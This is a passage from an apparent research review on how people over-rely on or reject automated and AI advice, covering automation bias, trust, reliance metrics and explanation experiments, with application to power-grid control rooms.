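Take strategies A, B and C from the earlier example, with a penalty that combines line loading, switching and cost. If one switching action counts as much as two percentage points of loading, B scores 99, A scores 100 and C scores 109.5, and lower is better. If the software recommends A, following it is an error by the strict definition, because B is better. If it recommends C, following it is also an error. A count of right and wrong treats these two mistakes alike. It makes more sense to measure

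loss = penalty of the chosen option − penalty of the best available option

which is 1 for A and 10.5 for C.

This works only if everybody accepts the weights, since a higher weight on switching would make A the best option instead of B. An experimenter can tell participants the weights or ask operators for theirs beforehand, but the weights have to be fixed before a choice can be called wrong.

Dominated choices avoid this difficulty. A dominates C, so choosing C is a mistake under any positive weights. Researchers can recommend C and count how often people choose it. This would directly test indicator-based explanation, because a table with all three strategies contains everything a person needs to reject C. The test requires that participants have no good reason to prefer C that the table omits, such as a maintenance crew in a substation that A uses. The count doesn't measure poor choices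 between A and B, so it can complement the loss but not replace it.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) splits the lost score into two parts. It looks at cases where the person's own judgment differs from the AI's, and compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who uses the same information perfectly. *Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and *discrimination loss* from following it in the wrong cases.

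Suppose an operator and the software disagree 100 times. The software's plan is better in 60 cases and the operator's in 40, and each good choice earns one point. If the available information is always enough to identify the better plan, an ideal decision-maker scores 100. Always following the software scores 60, so careful judgment can add at most 40 points. An operator who follows the software 80 times, rightly in 50 cases and wrongly in 30, and is right to reject it in 10 of the other 20 also scores 60.

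Someone who followed the software 80 times but chose the cases perfectly would have scored 80. The operator therefore lost 20 points by following it too often and another 20 by picking the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the 40 points at stake, so both come to 0.5. Better information about the software's overall reliability might reduce the first loss, but reducing the second would require helping the operator judge individual cases.

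Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker also helps with wrong recommendations that nobody could have recognised. In the earlier wind example, a bad forecast hid the overload that strategy B would cause. Judged by the outcome, an operator who chose B followed wrong advice. But if the operator had only the table to go on, the ideal decision-maker would have chosen B too, so the method would record no loss. An experiment in which participants cannot detect the errors can measure only how readily they accept advice. To measure discrimination between right and wrong advice, researchers have to include a clue, such as a live reading that contradicts the forecast.

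### Trust questionnaires

It is much easier to ask people whether they trust a tool than to set up wrong recommendations and count what happens. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 also used questionnaires or other subjective ratings, on matters such as trust, confidence and usefulness. (The reviewers admitted only studies that measured behaviour too.)

Questionnaire answers are only loosely related to behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. In the hotel review experiment, relative AI reliance rose by nine points when words were highlighted. A trust questionnaire alone would have missed this change, because average trust was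 4.45 out of 7 without highlighting and 4.40 with it.

Sometimes "reliance" refers to questionnaire answers. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares a dashboard with a chatbot for industrial tasks and measures "intended reliance", or how willing people say they are to use the system for later decisions. This measure helps predict whether people will use a tool, but it cannot show over-reliance, because a person may be willing to use a good tool and still refuse its bad advice.

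Even among the 22 behavioural studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, none took place in a control room. The tasks ranged from hotel reviews and loan approvals to medical diagnosis. They found that 20 of the studies used lay people or crowd workers, that yes-or-no tasks were the most common, and that most studies measured one-off interactions. They also found no agreement on which measures to use, so an "over-reliance" figure from one experiment may not be comparable with one from another.

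### Measuring change over weeks of use

An operator may use the same tool for years, and their first week with it may not be typical. Some people come to accept every recommendation, others get tired of the alerts and ignore them, and others learn when the tool is weak. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) found that only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they looked at dealt with such changes.

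They propose measuring four effects. Here is what they could look like on day 60 of a trial, with invented figures for the share of good decisions:

| Operators on day 60 | Good decisions |
|---|---|
| Have never had the tool | 70% |
| Get it for the first time | 78% |
| Have had it every day | 74% |
| Had it for 59 days and now lose it | 66% |

The *immediate effect* compares first-time users with people who have never had the tool, and is +8 points here. The *habituation effect* compares daily users with first-time users, and is −4. These add up to the *global effect* of +4, the only one most trials aim to estimate. The *skilling effect* compares people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it. It is also −4 here, which suggests that operators have lost some skill.

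To estimate all four, Wang and Baiocchi would give the tool to some people throughout and never to others. The rest would either start using it or lose it at staggered times. A simpler method is to toss a coin before each decision to determine whether the tool is on. By day 60, however, everyone would have used the tool for about half of their decisions. Decisions made without it would come from people who already know it, and decisions made with it would come from people who have had only half the normal exposure. If people accept more advice as they get used to the tool, this comparison gives a biased estimate of what would happen with the tool always on.

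A negative habituation effect may mean that people have started to accept wrong advice or to ignore right advice. Wang and Baiocchi suggest follow-up interviews to find out which. Researchers could also track the over-reliance and under-reliance rates separately over time if they know which advice was wrong.

Such a trial would be difficult to run in a control room. The paper's illustration uses 20 decision-makers for only five time periods, and longer trials need more people. The method also assumes that one person's decisions do not depend on whether colleagues have the tool, but operators on the same shift talk to each other and hand over plans. Finally, it assumes that the algorithm stays fixed, but TenneT's developers may revise the GridOptions shortlist every month.

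## Why do people defer to automated advice?

The idea of automation bias comes from aircraft cockpits. By the 1990s, airliner computers monitored the engines, planned efficient routes and gave crews instructions when something failed. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues suspected that people with such aids stopped checking things for themselves, and called this tendency automation bias.

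Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them that they could check five other signs of fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

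### A simulated flight with an imperfect aid

To find out whether an aid makes people less watchful, researchers also need a group that works without one. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes such an experiment with 80 students, who were not recruited as pilots. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target centred on a screen while watching several gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map.

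These 100 events were spread over eight flights of about eight minutes each. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to press. It was right on 88 events, silent on six and wrong on six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
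| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

People make an *omission error* when they miss an event because the aid did not flag it, and a *commission error* when they follow a wrong directive without checking it or despite evidence against it. The students often made both, but they did better with the aid than without it. They gained about eleven correct responses where the aid was right and lost about six where it was silent or wrong.

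Students with the aid also had perfectly accurate gauges. Their average score was 88.7, hardly better than the 88 they would have scored by always following the aid's advice without looking at the gauges.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability. On average they estimated that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its directives were right, when the true figure was 94% for both. On a trust questionnaire, they would have seemed to trust it too little. Students who followed more wrong directives tended to feel that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map, but they were asked about this after the flights and may have been explaining their own behaviour to themselves.

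The earlier formulas measure over-reliance in the form of commission errors. They miss omission errors because they only cover cases where someone follows or refuses a recommendation. If a bad forecast hides an overload, GridOptions will propose nothing, and an operator who has stopped looking for trouble elsewhere will miss the overload without having followed any advice.

### Did they look at the gauges?

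The students may have made commission errors because they didn't look at the gauges, or because they looked but believed the aid instead. To test which, Skitka gave 70 other students a written emergency. There is a loud bang and a smell of smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. The students decided which engine to shut down in 18 versions, which varied the reliability of each source and the distance to the nearest airport.

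When participants were shown both sources, they mostly followed the more reliable one and showed no general preference for the computer. They showed no general preference in two more scenarios either, one about a car and one about a nuclear power plant. Skitka concluded that commission errors, in which people follow incorrect automated advice, happen mainly because people don't check.

This seems right, but the written scenarios made the task very easy because participants didn't have to notice the contradiction while steering and were told each source's reliability as a percentage. The scenarios show that people can weigh a computer against other evidence sensibly when they see the two side by side, but in a control room, the live reading that contradicts a forecast is often on another screen.

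In the car and power plant scenarios, one source called for action, such as stopping the car or shutting down the reactor, and the other indicated that nothing was wrong. Students tended to side with whichever source called for action, especially when acting was safe or doing nothing might be disastrous. Control-room software mostly recommends actions, so an operator who accepts an unnecessary switching plan may be reacting to a possible overload, and might have accepted the same plan from a colleague.

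### Misuse, disuse and trust

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance on automation *misuse* and neglect of automation that would have helped *disuse*. Misuse leads people to monitor automation badly or make biased decisions. False alarms are a common cause of disuse.

False alarms can be frequent even when a tool is quite good, because the events it looks for are rare. Suppose it checks 1,000 hours of grid operation, 10 of which will have an overload. It catches 9 of the 10 and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other 990 hours, or about 50 times. Only 9 of its roughly 59 warnings are real. Operators who start ignoring the warnings would be wrong to do so 9 times, but would avoid about 50 needless responses. Reducing false alarms usually means missing more real overloads, so whoever sets the warning threshold strongly influences whether people misuse the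 tool or don't use it.

John Lee and Katrina See argue in *Trust in Automation* (2004) that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for people to understand completely. People base this trust on how well the system has performed, how it works and what its designers built it to do. Trust should match what the system can do (*calibration*) and change noticeably when that ability changes (*resolution*). A dispatcher who trusts a tool equally on a quiet Sunday and in a snowstorm has poor resolution, even if their trust is about right on average.

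Discrimination requires something close to resolution. But trust cannot fully explain deference, since the students in Skitka's study underrated their aid and still followed most of its wrong directives. Lee and See also held that trust guides reliance but does not determine it.

### Attention

A third account explains deference by limited attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) brings together research on automation bias and on *complacency*, which means monitoring an automated system less well than one would monitor the same process by hand. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. For example, it makes sense for an operator to concentrate on the joystick while an automated aid monitors the gauges, as long as the aid doesn't fail.

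Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias depend on similar processes. Both affect experts as well as novices, and practice alone does not remove them. People can also look straight at contrary evidence and fail to take it in. In a 1998 study, *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots in simulated flights with highly automated cockpits were likely to "remember" expected cues that had never been there. An operator may likewise be sincere but mistaken in saying afterwards that the live readings agreed with the forecast.

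On this account, the operator's other tasks matter a great deal. An operator can check the recommendation against a table of indicators, but someone who is on the phone to a substation may read only the top row. The indicators can also go unmonitored, as other automated outputs can.

### What makes people check less

The first cause is that deferring saves mental effort. Skitka and colleagues write, "Most people will take the road of least cognitive effort." The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international panel of experts, cites a randomised trial in which 2,784 participants labelled data with help from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra work. The participants were not operators, but operators in a control room may face a similar choice when accepting a plan takes one click and working out an alternative takes half an hour.

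Telling people to verify automated advice does not seem to help much. In another of Skitka's experiments, with 144 students on the same flight task, some were told they *must* verify every directive, and some saw the word "Verify" next to each one. Neither measure reduced commission errors. A group taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong directives (2.59 of 6, against 3.84 with the standard instructions) but missed just as many events that the aid failed to report.

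A long run of good advice makes checking feel pointless, and most checks do find nothing. If a recommendation takes ten minutes to check and one in a hundred is wrong, an operator will spend nearly 17 hours checking for each error found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the error would do. Few people calculate this. They check, find nothing, and gradually check less, which psychologists call *learned carelessness*. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people monitoring an automated system noticed its failures much less often if its reliability had stayed constant than if it had varied. A consistently reliable tool may therefore be harder to supervise than one whose reliability visibly varies.

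Over months, people may also lose the ability to check automated advice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects research linking sustained use of AI with reduced vigilance, weaker critical thinking and loss of skill. It also argues that users who learn a task with an AI may never acquire the knowledge they need to take over from it. The paper draws on many kinds of work and does not test operators. For grid operators, never acquiring the knowledge could be a greater danger than losing it, because today's senior operators learned to find remedies by hand, while their successors may learn by choosing from a list of recommendations.

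People also defer more when a decision is difficult. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, report that people depend more on an AI as the number of variables grows. In the experiments they cite, four variables count as low complexity and twelve as high. A GridOptions table with 20 strategies and five indicators would have 100 values, not counting data for individual hours or lines. People also rely more on advice when the data conflict than when the answer is obvious. Many of the studies that found automation bias involved predicting the future from incomplete data, as day-ahead congestion planning does.

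Time pressure has a less clear effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, found that it did not make automation bias more frequent, although the pathologists moved further towards the AI's suggestions when they were short of time. That could make a mistake larger when it does occur. (Experiments on choosing routes, described later, vary workload more directly.)

The last cause is the feeling that somebody else is responsible. In the experiment with 144 students, pairs made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. Mosier and colleagues tried holding their pilots accountable, and it had no significant effect. But pilots who *felt* accountable for how they worked with the automation, whatever the experimenters had told them, double-checked more and made fewer errors. This may only mean that conscientious pilots feel responsible and also check their instruments.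 Operators are already formally answerable, and these results suggest that a rule making them so will not do much by itself.

### Do experts defer less?

Ziadeh and Knoche think much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people who had little reason to care. They counted nine studies of AI assistance that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all gave domain experts tasks that suited their work. Of the studies that found bias, five gave paid online participants tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and two gave domain experts tasks unlike their own jobs. Three gave experts suitable tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias.

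The count is imprecise because the list of nine includes one study twice, while the groups of five, two and three add up to ten. The studies are also few and differ in task, interface and participants, so they can't isolate the effect of expertise, and a study with few experts may miss a real bias. Still, people paid to finish quickly probably check advice less carefully than doctors do.

A study of radiologists suggests the opposite. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays on the standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

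| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These were professionals working in their own field, so a lack of knowledge or interest cannot easily explain the result. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got over half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. That group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

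The figures probably exaggerate the harm the advice did, because they compare cases with right and wrong suggestions but do not include the radiologists' accuracy without any suggestion. The radiologists might have made some of the mistakes anyway. Only five of the radiologists were very experienced. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how doctors respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, rather than how they work with a tool they know.

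A smaller experiment did compare readings with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both ways. For scans where the software raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the AI and only 23.3% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7%. For very experienced readers, it was 63.3% both times. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings, but the pattern fits the idea that experience protects people from wrong advice.

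The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* tended to keep their first assessment whether the AI was right or wrong. In about 7% of cases, they showed automation bias "in its purest form", giving up a correct assessment for a wrong suggestion.

Part of the disagreement may come from when people saw the AI's suggestion. The pathologists made up their minds before seeing it, while the radiologists saw it before giving their rating. Ziadeh and Knoche also report that people rely more on an AI that shows its recommendation before they have formed a view. If so, expertise protects people from over-reliance mainly when they apply it before seeing the advice, as grid operators do when they sketch a remedy by hand before opening the tool, though none of these studies tested operators.

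### Refusing good advice

People also reject advice they should have taken. The best-known experiments are by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who introduced the term *algorithm aversion* in 2015. Their participants, students and people recruited online, could earn money by relying on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts and err were less willing to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes.

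Operators' trust also drops after an automated system first fails, and recovers slowly. They can therefore stop using a tool after one failure, even if it has given good advice for a year. How much trust they should lose depends on the cause of the failure. If a wind forecast was wrong, the tool's advice may be as good as before on calm days, and a sensible operator would become more careful only in windy weather. An operator who stops using the tool altogether makes the same mistake as a complacent user, which Lee and See call poor resolution, but by trusting the tool too little.

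*What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compares how often people reject correct advice and follow incorrect advice, among both cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and the general public. Participants first made an identification themselves, then saw what a decision aid recommended and could change their answer. In both groups, refusing correct advice was significantly more common than switching to incorrect advice. The cadets were less likely than the public to accept incorrect advice, seemingly because of their training, but about as reluctant to accept correct advice.

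It is less certain that they disliked algorithms in particular. A participant who never changed an answer, simply out of attachment to it, would score zero on automation bias and 100% on algorithm aversion. People in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel review experiment also mostly kept their first answer, whether the AI was right or wrong. An experiment can show aversion to algorithms specifically only if it also offers the same advice from a human.

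Under-reliance is also easy to overlook. An operator who follows a bad plan overloads a line and sets off an alarm. But if the operator refuses a free switching plan and instead pays power stations €70,000 to shift their output, the grid stays within its limits, and nobody may find out that the plan would have worked.

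## Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

If people follow wrong advice mainly because they don't check it, an explanation might help by giving them something to check, but it might also make the advice more convincing. Researchers have tested this many times, mostly with explanations that contain no indicators: highlighted words, similar past cases, lists of what the software recognised, or a few sentences of reasoning. Most participants were online workers. A few studies used professionals such as doctors, and none used people who run technical systems. Unless noted otherwise, each study included some wrong advice.

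### More agreement, right or wrong

In early experiments, people who saw explanations made better decisions, but the software was much more accurate than the people. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with an AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that made people agree with this AI more often would have improved their score.

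Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 online participants rated 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. One group worked alone, a second saw the AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and the other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted text in the reviews or a short argument for the logic questions.

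On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Adding an explanation resulted in 88% accuracy. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the confidence display on any of the three tasks.

The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. People accepted the AI's answers more readily but hardly got better at telling right ones from wrong ones. On the book reviews, however, when the AI was wrong, people who saw its answer explained did 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were on reviews that people found easy,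 so participants noticed them and learned to discount the AI's advice.

They also tested a display that highlighted evidence for the other answer as well as the AI's own when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less with the uncertain advice, as intended, but their final accuracy did not rise.

### Understanding and liking an explanation

Researchers often evaluate an explanation by testing whether people can use it to predict what the software will do, or by asking whether they trust it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, examined whether either method predicts how well people decide. Participants saw photos of 24 plates of food and judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients in each. A simulated AI was right on three quarters of the plates. One type of explanation showed four plates that the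 AI considered similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised.

When 183 online participants only had to predict the AI's answer, they did equally well with both types of explanation (64%), and most preferred the similar plates. In a second experiment, 102 people had to make the decision themselves. Of these, 65 saw explanations, and most of them trusted and preferred the ingredient list. But they rejected only 48% of the wrong advice when they saw the ingredient list, compared with 63% when they saw similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

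Scores on the prediction test were equal, so they did not reveal this difference, and the people who made the decisions preferred the worse explanation. A grid company that chooses a display by asking its operators which they like best could also pick the worse one. Explanations raised overall accuracy from 68% to 74%, but someone who accepted all the advice would have scored 75%.

### Cheap and expensive checks

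In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations did so little in most earlier experiments because checking them was about as much work as doing the task. They treat over-reliance as a choice about effort, though not necessarily a conscious one. A person can do the task alone, check the advice, or simply accept it. Suppose an operator needs 30 minutes to work out a remedy by hand. If the explanation takes 25 minutes to check, checking saves almost no time, and accepting the advice unchecked is tempting. If it takes two minutes, checking is much more attractive.

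One study tested this with mazes. Online participants had to say which of four exits the path from the start led to. An AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted route to that exit, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, those who saw the highlighted route followed wrong advice less often in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares). The route made no detectable difference in small mazes (10 by 10) or medium ones (25 by 25), though the estimate for medium mazes was in the same direction.

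Four more experiments varied the costs and benefits:

- Some participants got the same route as written directions ("left, left, up, right"). They followed wrong advice more often than people who saw it highlighted, and about as often as people with no explanation.
- In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this followed wrong advice.
- When a correct answer in the largest mazes earned 50 cents and not one cent, people followed less wrong advice.
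- Participants would give up more pay for a highlighted route than for a written one, and more in medium mazes than in small ones.

The written directions are the most interesting case for control rooms because they contained everything a person needed to catch the error, but tracing them through the maze took too much work. An accurate table of performance indicators can also fail to help operators catch a wrong recommendation if checking it takes too much work.

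Money also mattered in five experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*. They gave 3,132 participants difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong by design. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones made people seek and follow the advice less. Even so, they admitted to not knowing the answer far less often than people who had no AI. This fits the cost-benefit account, but effort and reward clearly don't explain everything. (The experiments tested bare advice, without explanations.)

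The maze results also depend on the errors being easy to spot. Every wrong explanation had a visible flaw that anyone could recognize without expertise. When a plan's forecast is wrong, an overloaded line is not visible in the plan in that way.

### The verification argument

Fok and Weld (2023), who had both worked on Bansal and colleagues' experiment, generalise the idea in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation helps a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They compare a good explanation to the solution of a hard puzzle, such as colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbours match. Finding a solution may take a long time, but checking one only requires looking at each border.

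Most explanations describe how the software reached its answer, which usually doesn't show whether the answer is right. If an AI gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can verify the answer from that sentence. If it labels a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may conclude that the film is terrible. An AI can also reach the right answer for a wrong reason, and a careful person who sees that reason may reject good advice.

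As evidence, they sort 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation. They then check each result for *complementary performance*, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. All five results with verifiable explanations showed it. Of the other 24, 21 did not, and in the remaining three, people also achieved it when they saw only the recommendation and the AI's confidence.

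The match is so perfect that it is almost suspicious, because Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known. Complementary performance is also a stricter test than an operator needs, since an interface could help people refuse dangerous advice and still leave them less accurate on average than the software.

The experiments above partly support the rule. The highlighted routes and the beer reviews fit it well. The written directions are harder to fit, since they allowed verification but didn't help. Fok and Weld would answer that verification is a matter of degree and that its usefulness depends on how much effort checking takes, which brings their rule close to the cost-benefit account. The plates of food are also hard to fit, because an explanation helped without allowing verification. Neither explanation showed how much fat was on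 the plate, but people rejected more wrong advice with one than with the other. In one case the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and comparing the photos exposed the mistake. So an explanation can help by revealing a mistake, even if it doesn't show which answer is right.

One of Fok and Weld's thought experiments applies directly to control rooms. A person has to decide which of a maze's three exits has the shortest path from the start. The AI recommends one exit and draws the path to it. The person can confirm that the path is valid but not that it is the shortest. Fok and Weld expect this explanation to fail, and expect one that draws the shortest path to all three exits to succeed. They didn't test this, but the reasoning is hard to fault. "Strategy A keeps the line at 92%" is like the single path, because it supports the claim that A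 works but doesn't show whether another strategy would work better.

### How much is left to explain?

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, ask how much any explanation could add to what a person can already infer. Their benchmark is again an ideal decision-maker who uses the available information perfectly. Software computes an explanation from the case data and its own prediction, so an ideal decision-maker who has both learns nothing new from the explanation. Explanations can help only because real people don't extract everything from the data.

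They define three quantities:

theoretic value = ideal score with all the case data − ideal score with only the general odds

human-complementary value = ideal score with all the case data − ideal score with only people's own decisions

behavioural value = people's actual score with the explanation − their actual score without it

Suppose 60% of a tool's plans are good, so accepting them all scores 60. Someone who used all the data perfectly would score 90, so the theoretic value is 30 points. If the operators' own decisions already contain enough information to score 85, an explanation can add at most 5 points. If they contain only enough to score 65, an explanation can add up to 25 points, so a gain of 4 is small.

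Guo and colleagues then reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews, along with Bansal and colleagues' beer and book reviews:

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Influential words highlighted | +10 points (7 to 13) |
| Fake hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 points (4 to 11) |
| Fake hotel reviews | Random words highlighted | +7 points (3 to 10) |
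| Book reviews | Four types | 0 to +1 point |
| Beer reviews | Four types | −2 to 0 points |

People are bad at spotting fake reviews. Their own decisions captured only about a fifth of the available information, which left a lot of room for improvement. In the beer review task, people could already tell whether a review was positive, and the explanations contained hardly anything that their own decisions didn't already reflect. Guo and colleagues point out that a small trial without explanations would have predicted this difference. A grid company could likewise first measure how often operators pick a poor plan unaided.

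In the third row of the table, however, highlighting random words worked almost as well as highlighting the right ones, even though random words can't help anyone judge a review. The AI was far more accurate than the people in this task, so they could have improved their decisions just by agreeing with it more often. The method counts any improvement in decisions as value, which is reasonable if the aim is better decisions on average, but such an improvement doesn't show that people became better at rejecting wrong advice.

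Guo and colleagues reject Fok and Weld's rule that useful explanations must be verifiable. They argue that an explanation may prompt people to make better use of what they already know, for instance by warning them that the model is unreliable. They are right that explanations can improve decisions without helping people verify anything, and the random highlights may be the clearest example. But Fok and Weld's rule still looks like the better guide for catching a particular wrong recommendation.

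Indicators are promising under either view. An operator could in principle use the forecast and the grid model to work out how heavily a plan would load each line, but nobody can do this in their head, so a simulation result can add a great deal.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has not overturned the early findings. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 results on AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality. Such an average can easily include a few tasks where explanations help a lot.

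Explanations may have weak effects partly because people barely read them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 online participants to predict which university students would drop out. Participants decided alone, then saw the AI's suggestion, which was right 73% of the time, and decided again. For one student, the explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants shown that explanation missed the instruction. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation.

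Accuracy still rose from 65.5% before the suggestion to 72.3% after it, about the AI's own level. We can't credit the explanations for this rise, because the figure includes 72 people who saw none. Participants spent only about half as long on a suggestion that matched their first choice, and the hidden instruction appeared in a case where the two always matched. Skimming makes sense most of the time when there is nothing to resolve, so the participants were not simply careless. But it is dangerous when an operator and a tool make the same mistake, because the operator then skims the explanation when it is most important to read it closely.

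Fluent text from language models has renewed the worry about persuasion. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when it explained itself and 37.5% when it gave only its confidence. The first version of their paper used the term "Persuasion Paradox". A revision in August 2026 dropped the term and reported that the differences between the four kinds of support just missed statistical significance (p = .055). The gap is large enough to take seriously, but it is not yet established.

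*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that came closer to real work. In it, 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals submitted to a real competition on health equity. The evaluators were 72 experts and 156 community screeners, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, and some saw the same recommendation with a written rationale. Lane and colleagues derive the "oversight paradox" of their title from the evaluators' 3,002 decisions.

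Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports on a newer version in which recommendations alone improved decisions, as judged against an independent expert panel. Adding the rationale made people comply more but did not improve decisions. They became especially ready to follow advice to reject, so they turned down more proposals that the panel would have let through. They also overrode wrong advice less often. The verification argument predicts this, because even a sensible paragraph on why a health project will fail doesn't show readers whether it would have failed.

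Explanations can also make people less likely to accept advice. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* describes an older field experiment at a fashion company, where employees decided how many products to send to each store. It compared two models of similar quality, one that employees could interpret and one that was opaque to them. When employees felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the opaque model and got better results with it. People who only partly understand an explanation may find reasons in it to overrule good advice.

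Results in medicine are more hopeful. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study in which visual annotations helped clinicians make better decisions, and ignoring correct advice did more damage than following wrong advice. A mark on a scan is fairly easy to check because it shows the reader where to look, though the reader needs training. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that in skin cancer diagnosis, non-experts deferred to an AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) reports, from research with primary care physicians and lay people, that explanations can do more harm than good in some situations.

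Expertise protects people less when there is no right answer. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, gave 50 specialists in causal analysis an AI agent to help them study data and recommend a policy. At four points in the analysis, the agent made the best honest case for one of two defensible methods, chosen by coin flip. The specialists chose the method it favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked later to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. This was not over-reliance, because neither method was wrong. But grid operators face similar choices when one plan has lower loading and another needs less switching, and an operator who hears a good argument for either plan may accept it without weighing the trade-off themselves.

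### What an indicator has to do

How much work an operator needs to do to check a recommendation depends on what might be wrong with it. Suppose the software recommends the dominated strategy C from the earlier example. If the screen also shows strategy A, the operator can reject C after three comparisons. Otherwise, the operator would have to find and simulate A by hand, which might take half an hour, and the indicators would not have saved any work.

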